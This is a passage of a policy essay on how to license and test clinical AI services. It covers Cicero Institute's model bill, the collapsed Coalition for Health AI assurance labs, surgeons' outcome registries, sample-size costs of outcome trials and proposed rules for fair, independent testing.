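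In its favor, the bill requires a human comparison, which Utah's agreement with Doctronic does not. It also puts the burden of proof on the company at this stage and requires annual reports afterward showing that the system still meets the benchmarks. A state could choose to apply this part strictly.

### Who could block a restriction

Elsewhere the bill puts the burden of proof on the state. AI services would be "presumed authorized" unless someone identified a specific safety risk backed by data. Any rule or benchmark that materially limited what a licensed AI could do or its ability to enter the market would need written findings of a risk to patients, proof that no milder restriction would work, and the votes of two-thirds of an advisory board.

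The board would have nine members: four licensed clinicians, one member of the public and four people with expertise in fields such as health technology, AI or regulation. A restriction would need a two-thirds majority, or six votes, so none could pass unless at least one of the four technology and policy experts agreed. The four clinicians could block a restriction by voting together. The governor would appoint all nine members and could remove them at any time without giving a reason. The section on the board doesn't bar members from owning shares in the companies they regulate, although a state's general ethics law might.

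The benchmarks for a full license could fall under this rule. A company could argue that the first set of human benchmarks is a new barrier to entry. If the argument succeeded, the test that protects patients would need six votes to be adopted.

Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI*, a summary aimed at companies and investors, calls this "anti-capture voting". The worry about capture is well founded, because North Carolina's dentists used their board to drive out cheaper teeth whiteners. But George Stigler would have expected an industry to ask for a requirement that makes it hard to restrict that industry. The bill would also stop every other licensing board from making rules that discourage clinicians from using a licensed AI. Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act*, a shorter summary for the public, promises that "the Medical Board" will verify safety data before granting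 full access, but under version 2.0 a state's medical board would have no such role.

### Records and damages

The bill would require companies to keep a copy of every version of their system, including its weights and instructions, so that an auditor could replay the decision made about a particular patient. It exempts parts that the company can't access, and gives general-purpose language models as an example. Many companies build their products on someone else's model. For them, the exemption would cover the part that did most of the reasoning, and the auditor would have only the instructions around it.

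A small company can't preserve a model it has never held, so the exemption makes some sense. The bill could instead have required a full record of the model's inputs and outputs, or required the model's owner to keep a copy of it. The bill also lets companies delete their records after two years, and many states give injured patients at least that long to sue.

Under the bill, a licensed company would owe its patients the same kind of duty that a doctor does. It would need malpractice insurance comparable to a specialist's and a bond of at least $50,000. The bill's example is cover of $1 million per claim and $3 million in total, though the amount is meant to reflect how many patients the company sees. With those limits, a flaw that injured 100 people would leave $30,000 of cover for each.

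During the provisional period, the bill would cap damages for pain, disability and other non-financial losses, with each state setting the amount. Patients could still recover lost income and medical costs in full, and the cap wouldn't apply to gross negligence or worse. Many states already limit such damages for doctors' mistakes, so this is less of a special favor than it looks. But the cap would apply while the AI was least proven, and it would fall hardest on people with little income to lose, such as children and the retired. The doctor each company names as medical director would not be automatically liable for what the AI did.

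Utah is considering the opposite approach. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the state's AI office posted a draft on November 24 that would hold the company responsible as a provider, with no protection from malpractice claims. The office says the language is "not set in stone".

### Who backs the bill

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, founded the Cicero Institute. He also runs 8VC, a venture capital firm whose investments include health care companies. The bill's main sponsor therefore belongs to a group that would profit from it, though that doesn't make the bill wrong.

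Earlier versions of the bill reached the legislatures of Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Cicero's lobbyists spoke for the bill in both states, and Montana may be next. AFT's *Healthcare workers warn* describes the campaign from its opponents' side. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses that writes model laws, has posted a nearly identical draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, for its members to debate. The draft becomes official ALEC policy only if they approve it.

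In January, Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act* (2026) first proposed an independent board of 11 members that would regulate the companies. Iowa General Assembly's *House Study Bill 766* copied that structure. Iowa's board would have granted the licenses itself, and its two-thirds vote requirement covered rules but did not mention benchmarks. By August, Cicero had cut the board to nine members, made it advisory, given final authority to a state official and extended the two-thirds vote to benchmarks. Version 2.1, posted on September 25, kept the automatic license, the two-thirds vote and the damages cap.

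The unions' criticism is only partly accurate. The bill provides for lawsuits, insurance and the loss of a license, although Michael Massey, a doctor in training quoted by the AFT, says there doesn't seem to be "any accountability" under it. The AFT has better reason to worry about the clauses against protecting professions' economic interests, which hospitals might use to attack rules on how many nurses they must employ.

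### Cicero's bill and the AMA's framework

In a footnote, the American Medical Association's October framework defines licensure as authorization for an AI "to operate in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine". This removes some of the apparent conflict with the AMA's November policy against licensing AI as a physician. Cicero's bill uses the same word to mean licensing the company as a provider.

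| | Cicero's model bill | AMA's framework and policies |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A state official, with a board that can block restrictions | Clinical experts and specialty societies set standards, with the FDA overseeing generative AI |
| Compared with what | A "reasonably prudent" human provider, with no measured error rate | Evidence and continuing performance, with no stated human baseline or pass mark |
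| If evidence is missing | The AI can start on a provisional license but can't get a full one | The AI gets no clinical authority |
| Who pays for harm | The company and its insurer, except for losses above the cap | Developer, hospital or doctor, depending on who could have prevented it |

Under each proposal, the judges are likely to be sympathetic to its sponsor. The AMA's rule on missing evidence is safer for patients who already have a doctor. But an AI can't produce evidence from real care until someone lets it treat patients, and the AMA hasn't explained how much supervised use it would accept. Cicero's provisional license specifies this but requires too few safeguards. Waiting for evidence also harms people who can't see a doctor at all, and the AMA's framework gives that harm less weight than Cicero's bill does.

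### The vendors' case

Companies complain that approval is slow, that no pathway exists for a service that is neither a device nor a doctor, and that the boards in charge include their competitors.

The complaint about speed is partly right. The company behind IDx-DR, the AI that checks eyes for damage from diabetes, was founded in 2010, and the FDA authorized the product in 2018. But the FDA's review took only about three months. Most of the time went into building the system and running the trial that showed it worked, and a faster regulator couldn't have skipped the trial without losing that evidence.

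The missing pathway is a stronger point. The Cicero Institute argues that companies must either go through a long federal process for devices or sell apps to consumers with little oversight, and that insurers have no way to pay for care an AI provides by itself. Illinois's ban on AI therapy, which left general chatbots in place, shows the result. State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July, Tanner reports. Companies have asked federal officials for a single national license, according to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*.

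People with nothing to sell have also proposed licensing clinical AI, so the idea doesn't depend on Cicero's version of it. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* describes a proposal by Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter to license it through a new federal office.

Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, argues against treating AI agents as clinicians. An agent is "a technology product sold for profit", he writes, and it can affect more people in a day than any clinician. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) summarizes what follows from this as independent checks of promotional claims and control over the conditions in which people use the product. The history of Epic's sepsis model supports the call for independent checks, because the model would have qualified for a license based on the company's own figures.

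The vendors are right that professional boards have a stake in how AI is judged, but so do the vendors, and their proposals describe the boards' conflict of interest much better than their own. Cicero's bill has detailed protections against doctors who want to keep AI out, but far less detailed ones against companies that want to hide a poor result.

Still, vendors pay for much of the public evidence on these systems. The company behind IDx-DR paid for the trial that tested it. OpenAI paid for the first study at Penda's clinics in Kenya, and it published GDPval even though a competitor's model scored highest. In 2024 Epic released free software that hospitals can use to check how well AI models, including those from other companies, work on their own patients.

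## Who should set and run the tests

Doctors' groups and AI vendors both propose tests that their own side would largely control. Other bodies could set and run the tests, but each depends on someone for money or data, and that dependence usually explains the body's mistakes.

| Body | Who pays | Who votes | Who sees the data | What it tends to get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing board | License holders, through fees | Mostly members of the profession | The board, which sees complaints but few results | Treats outsiders more harshly than members |
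| Vendor-funded consortium | Member hospitals and companies | Representatives of its members | Members, on terms they agree | Settles for standards its members already meet |
| Government agency | Taxpayers, and sometimes companies through fees | Officials whom politicians appoint | The agency, which mostly sees what companies submit | Changes course after elections, or promotes what it regulates |
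| Independent tester | Grants, customers or the vendor | Its own managers | The tester, as far as the vendor allows | Gives up too much to keep its access |
| Outcome registry | Participating hospitals | Leaders of the profession | Participants, and the public if participants agree | Lets poor performers stay hidden and misses people who were never treated |

### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), the industry group that Brian Anderson heads, proposed the most ambitious American plan for independent testing. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), by CHAI's leaders, argued that the country had no public way to evaluate health AI objectively. Under the plan, laboratories would test products before hospitals bought them. Anderson expected about 30 laboratories and promised to publish report cards in an open registry, according to Healthcare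 Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*.

The Biden administration liked the idea, partly because the FDA lacked the staff to do the work. Two senior health officials joined the coalition's board as nonvoting members. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that founding health systems, including Mayo Clinic and Stanford, pledged $1.25 million, and that some startups paid with a share of their revenue. Researchers from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle led the coalition's working groups, according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*.

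Critics said the coalition had a conflict of interest. In June 2024, Republican lawmakers warned the FDA against handing its work to the coalition, which gave small companies no assured place in its governance. The venture capital firm a16z argued that Google, Microsoft and Mayo would control which rivals could enter the market. The firm invests in startups, so it had a stake too, but the coalition had no good answer to its argument. When about 80 people from the coalition's member organizations met in Las Vegas that October, they were still asking who would pay for the tests and how the laboratories would disclose their conflicts. At the time, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

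The plan collapsed in early 2025. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that hospitals cared more about monitoring the products they already had than about testing new ones before buying them. One rich hospital was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models. The closest thing to a laboratory came that May, when the company BeeKeeper AI began running different vendors' heart failure algorithms on patient data from two medical schools, inside a secure system.

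The laboratories had therefore already failed when the Trump administration attacked them. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, likened the coalition's role to putting Boeing in charge of airline safety. Their Washington Examiner op-ed, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, called it "regulatory outsourcing" and ruled out spending taxpayers' money on assurance laboratories. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. warned of a "regulatory cartel", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*. According to HealthExec's *Healthcare AI today* (2025), O'Neill had already told Politico that the coalition could become a cartel, and Anderson had told Politico that "everything we do is voluntary". Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition after the administration's disapproval became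 public.

The officials exaggerated when their op-ed said the Biden administration had given the coalition power to regulate, since O'Neill had told Politico that the coalition had no regulatory authority. But their worry about capture was reasonable. The health department's AI plan of January 2025 cited the coalition's proposal and considered rules to encourage private testing, and a voluntary standard backed by the government is hard for a small company to refuse. The op-ed offered no replacement. It welcomed suggestions for best practices from anyone but gave nobody the job of finding out whether the products work.

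Several certifiers have since appeared, but they mostly check something other than how well a tool performs. Another Fierce Healthcare article describes two of them. URAC, an accreditation body, reviews how a company or hospital manages AI. The Consumer Technology Association publishes a standard for predictive AI, but companies declare for themselves that they meet it.

The coalition has moved in the same direction. In 2025 it partnered with the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, and the two issued guidance that September (Joint Commission, 2025). In 2026 the coalition published playbooks for putting the guidance into practice, and the Joint Commission launched a certificate for hospitals, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The certificate shows that a hospital has sound rules for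 using AI. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that it does not evaluate individual products, so a hospital could earn it while running a sepsis alarm as poor as the one the Michigan researchers tested.

In July the coalition started a program to help public health agencies try generative AI, with up to 2,000 user accounts donated by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026). The agencies will gain experience, but the program's guides will be based on products donated by their makers. The laboratories were supposed to provide proof that the industry's tools work, but by December Anderson saw that proof as the industry's biggest obstacle, according to Hughes's *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (2026).

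### Surgeons who checked their own results

Professions have sometimes tested themselves this way. In 1986 the federal agency that ran Medicare published death rates for thousands of hospitals. Heart surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont thought the figures ignored how ill their patients were. Sipkoff's *Cardiologists Call Collaboration Heart of Effort To Improve Care* recounts how they began collecting their own data to prove the agency wrong, and were surprised to find it more right than wrong.

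*The 30-Year Influence of a Regional Consortium on Quality Improvement* (Iribarne, Leavitt and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the first 3,000 or so bypass operations, risk-adjusted death rates ranged from 2.3 to 5.7 percent across hospitals and from 2.2 to 9.3 percent across surgeons. *A regional prospective study of in-hospital mortality* (O'Connor, Plume and colleagues, 1991) found that differences between patients alone did not explain the variation. With about 130 operations per surgeon, some of the spread must have been chance.

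The group then tried to fix the problem. *A regional intervention*, its 1996 paper, covers all 23 heart surgeons in the three states. In 1990 and 1991 the surgeons received their results, trained in quality improvement methods and visited one another's hospitals. Visitors stood in the operating room and noted where the nurses stood, where the drugs were and how the anesthetist worked, then described what they had seen without criticizing it. Three times a year, each hospital also got a report that included individual surgeons' results with the names removed.

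Over the next 6,488 operations, *A regional intervention to improve the hospital mortality* (1996) reported 74 fewer deaths than expected, a 24 percent reduction. The death rate kept falling, from 3.4 percent in 1987–1999 to 1.8 percent in 2012–2017, although patients' predicted risk rose.

The study had no comparison group, and Ghali and colleagues found that deaths fell about as much in Massachusetts, which had no statewide program. Medicare death rates followed similar trends across the country. Iribarne and colleagues cite a 1998 study that found equally low death rates among Medicare bypass patients in northern New England and in New York, which published its surgeons' names. It is hard to show that either program caused the fall, but there is no sign in this evidence that keeping names private led to worse care.

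The method may not work elsewhere. Mark Chassin, a former New York State health commissioner, put its chance of working there at "about as close to zero as you can get", because the state had too many institutions, egos and rivalries.

### The thoracic surgeons' registry

The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, the specialty's main American association, has run a national registry since 1989. The registry covers more than 97 percent of the country's heart surgery and 8.3 million operations, according to *The Society of Thoracic Surgeons Adult Cardiac Surgery Database* (2025). Trained staff enter the data, and participants get reports comparing their risk-adjusted results with national ones, as Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2013) explain in *The Society of Thoracic Surgeons National Database*.

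An outside firm audits selected hospitals. In 2026 it is checking 125 items in each of 15 bypass or valve cases per hospital, plus five operations on the aorta (Society of Thoracic Surgeons, 2026). It also compares three months of each hospital's operating room log with the cases the hospital submitted. This comparison matters because the easiest way to hide a death is to leave the operation out of the submitted cases.

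Publication came later and is voluntary. In 2010 about a fifth of the country's heart surgery groups let Consumer Reports publish their ratings. Amednews (2010) reports that of the 221 groups that volunteered, 50 earned three stars, 166 earned two and only five had a poor rating of one star.

The share taking part in the society's own public reporting varied from 22.2 to 46.3 percent over the next four years, according to *The Society of Thoracic Surgeons voluntary public reporting initiative*. Among results that hospitals published, 23.2 percent were high-performing and 4.5 percent low-performing, compared with 7.6 and 13.8 percent of those they kept private. By these figures, the public could see about two-thirds of the high-performing results but only about one in six of the low-performing ones.

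The same study found no evidence that surgeons had begun to avoid risky patients, though it too covered only people who had surgery. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons also lets hospitals with good scores compare themselves with the national average in publicity, but not with another hospital, according to its *What is the STS National Database?*. A patient choosing between two hospitals would want to see them compared with each other.

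Voluntary publication can become nearly universal in a small country. *Building a patient-centred nationwide integrated cardiac care registry*, a Dutch study, reports that 28 of 30 hospitals published their angioplasty results in 2022, up from 21 in 2017. Only 26 of 72 hospitals published results for pacemakers, which were added to the registry later.

### What made surgeons accept it

Both groups of surgeons accepted measurement on favorable terms. They collected the data themselves, so they trusted it. In the National Quality Forum's *Improving Patient Choice*, David Shahian, who chaired the society's database committee, gave that trust as the reason so many surgeons take part. They also saw their results privately before anyone else did. The published ratings covered whole groups rather than individual surgeons, and joining was voluntary. CBS News' *Consumer Reports' Heart-Surgery Scorecard*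 credits those two conditions with calming surgeons' fears.

Outside pressure mattered as well. The New Englanders might never have counted their patients' deaths if a federal agency hadn't already produced a poor count. Heart surgery is also unusually easy to measure, since deaths are fairly common and come soon after the operation.

These terms kept patients from learning about the worst hospitals, which is a serious drawback for helping people choose a surgeon but matters much less for judging an AI. A human baseline is an average over many doctors, so a profession can provide one without naming anybody. Pooling thousands of cases also weakens the profession's best argument against publishing scores, that an individual's figure is mostly noise.

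### Why outcome tests cost so much

Suppose doctors cause serious harm in 0.5 percent of cases and an AI causes it in 0.6 percent. Across a million patients the difference is 1,000 people, so a regulator would want to know. The number of cases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The formula gives about 86,000 cases in each group, or 172,000 altogether.

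The doctors would harm about 430 people in such a trial and the AI about 516, a gap of 86. If the two were equally safe, chance would still typically produce a gap of around 30 in either direction. The trial has to be large enough that the real gap is much larger than the gap chance would typically produce.

| What rises | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Serious harm, from 0.5% to 0.6% | about 86,000 |
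| Serious harm, from 0.5% to 0.75% | about 15,600 |
| Serious harm, from 0.5% to 1% | about 4,700 |
| A missed step, from 10% to 12% | about 3,800 |

If following up each patient cost $50, the largest of these trials would cost $8.6 million for follow-up alone. A registry that had already established the doctors' rate from a very large number of cases could reduce that cost, because it would need only about 41,000 AI cases, less than a quarter of the trial's total. But without random assignment, the comparison would be only as reliable as the risk adjustment.

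### When to check the steps instead

The last row of the table shows the advantage of process measures. Missed steps are more common than deaths, so a tester can detect a one-fifth increase in missed steps with less than a twentieth of the cases needed to detect a one-fifth increase in deaths. This is useful only if missing the step affects outcomes.

Outcome data can show whether a process measure, such as checking patients' blood counts during surgery, is a good one. In northern New England, a technician who ran a heart-lung machine noticed during a hospital visit that these counts varied. The registry showed that patients with fewer red blood cells died more often, and hospitals now limit how low the count may go.

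Many surgeons stopped aspirin weeks before an operation because they feared bleeding, and a checklist based on that belief would have marked down the hospitals that continued it. When the group compared results, it found no harm from continuing. So an expensive outcome study can be worth the money if it shows which cheap measures to trust afterward.

Expert review is better than measuring outcomes when harm is rare, slow or obvious. If an AI tells someone with crushing chest pain to wait until Monday, an expert can recognize the mistake without outcome data from 86,000 patients. More than one expert should judge each case, so that the tester knows how often they disagree.

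### Rules for a fair test

Doctors and AI systems should be judged by the same measure, on comparable patients. Without that comparison, Utah couldn't tell whether Doctronic's system was an improvement. The burden falls on doctors, who would have to open their records and might learn that they do worse than software.

Risk adjustment should cover the people an AI turns away as well as those it treats. Utah's system sent 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and a vendor could improve its record by sending more. New York's surgeons were similarly tempted to turn away their sickest patients. If the tester counts everyone who asked for help, referring a difficult case elsewhere no longer removes it from the record. The tester would have to follow people the vendor never treated. It would also have to audit the vendor's records, because writing down more illnesses makes patients look sicker and could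 improve the vendor's score.

Anyone who could lose a job or a license because of a score should be able to check it and have mistakes corrected, as the Houston ruling required for teachers. Northern New England's registry compares its records with hospital billing data every two years to find missing cases. Rechecking costs money, and publishing a formula so that people can check their scores makes it easier to game.

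Openness also conflicts with the need for test cases that the vendor has never seen. OpenAI, for example, had seen problems from FrontierMath. A secure system like BeeKeeper's can help by running the software where the cases are kept. The tester could publish cases once it retires them and let an arbitrator look at current ones in a dispute, but doctors would have to spend time writing replacements.

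Every attempt at an official test should become public. Otherwise the public sees a flattering selection, as it did with Meta's models on Chatbot Arena and does with the surgeons' registry. A company could still practice in private, but it would have to register each official attempt beforehand and couldn't advertise a private score. Fewer companies may volunteer under this rule, since surgeons joined their registry partly because they could keep a bad result to themselves. The rule works best where a company needs the test to get a license or make a sale.

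Someone also has to decide in advance what happens if the evidence never arrives. When the coalition's laboratories fell through, hospitals kept buying AI tools by default. An executive at Signal1, which sells software for managing AI, described health systems going from 50 tools to 100 to 300. The Cicero Institute's bill would write a similar default into law by requiring a two-thirds vote for restrictions. A safer default would let a service continue at its current size under a doctor's review, but not expand or act alone until the results are in. People without a doctor would bear much of the harm from that delay, so the agency should have a deadline too, and missing it should lead to more reviewers instead of an automatic license.

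### Proposals for certification

The fullest proposals come from researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and their co-authors. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department. An AI would first have to match or beat the median recent human score on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialty exams. Then, much like a new doctor, it would treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. According to Penn LDI, its license would cover a defined set of tasks in a particular setting and expire after a year or two.

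The exam would do little to separate good systems from bad ones, because AI models have scored well on such questions for years. Approval would therefore depend almost entirely on the supervised stage, where the AI has to show "adequate performance". Unless the office measured clinicians on the same cases, it would have to guess what adequate means. Bergman does conclude from Epic's sepsis model that every hospital should measure results on its own patients, whatever the vendor reports.

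Developers' fees would pay for the office, as industry fees partly do for the FDA. Developers couldn't shop around for an easy tester, which makes this better than having them hire their own, but the office would still depend on the industry's money. The benchmarks would draw on specialty boards, the Joint Commission and the body that accredits doctors' training, so professions would have a large say in them. Federal certification would bind the states, but they would keep control of scope of practice, so a state could accept that an AI is competent and still reserve the task for doctors.

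Eric Bressman and colleagues also propose a license for AI that starts with exams and supervised work, but they would divide the oversight differently. The FDA would assess a system before release and state medical boards would handle complaints, with a federal body to coordinate them. Penn LDI lists a public database of disciplined models among the plan's features. The federal data bank on disciplined doctors is closed to the public, so patients would have more information about software than about their own physician. State boards are the weakest part of the plan, because they have often failed to act against doctors whom hospitals had already restricted.

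A 2026 Connecticut law sets up a pilot in which up to five private "independent verification organizations" will assess AI models, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). If developers can choose their verifier and pay it directly, the most lenient one will get the most business. The state could prevent this by assigning the verifier and collecting the fee itself.

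*Misaligned by design*, a Nordic paper on AI in primary care, argues that no new agency is needed. Existing medicines regulators and approved device testers would share the work with networks of family practices, and a body other than the vendor would decide whether a system passes. Regional testing would keep the cases close to the languages and patients the AI will be used with. The paper takes the content of its tests from the American laboratory network that never opened.

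The evidence supports dividing the job in a similar way. A government agency is best placed to set the pass mark and the default, because voters can at least remove the people in charge of it. The agency should also collect the fees and assign the testers, and vendors should have to give those testers access as a condition of sale. Registries are best placed to follow patients, and doctors should help choose which outcomes count. Each body would help make up for another's weakness, but the arrangement should be required by law. The coalition's plan relied on one administration's goodwill, and the next administration rejected it within a year.
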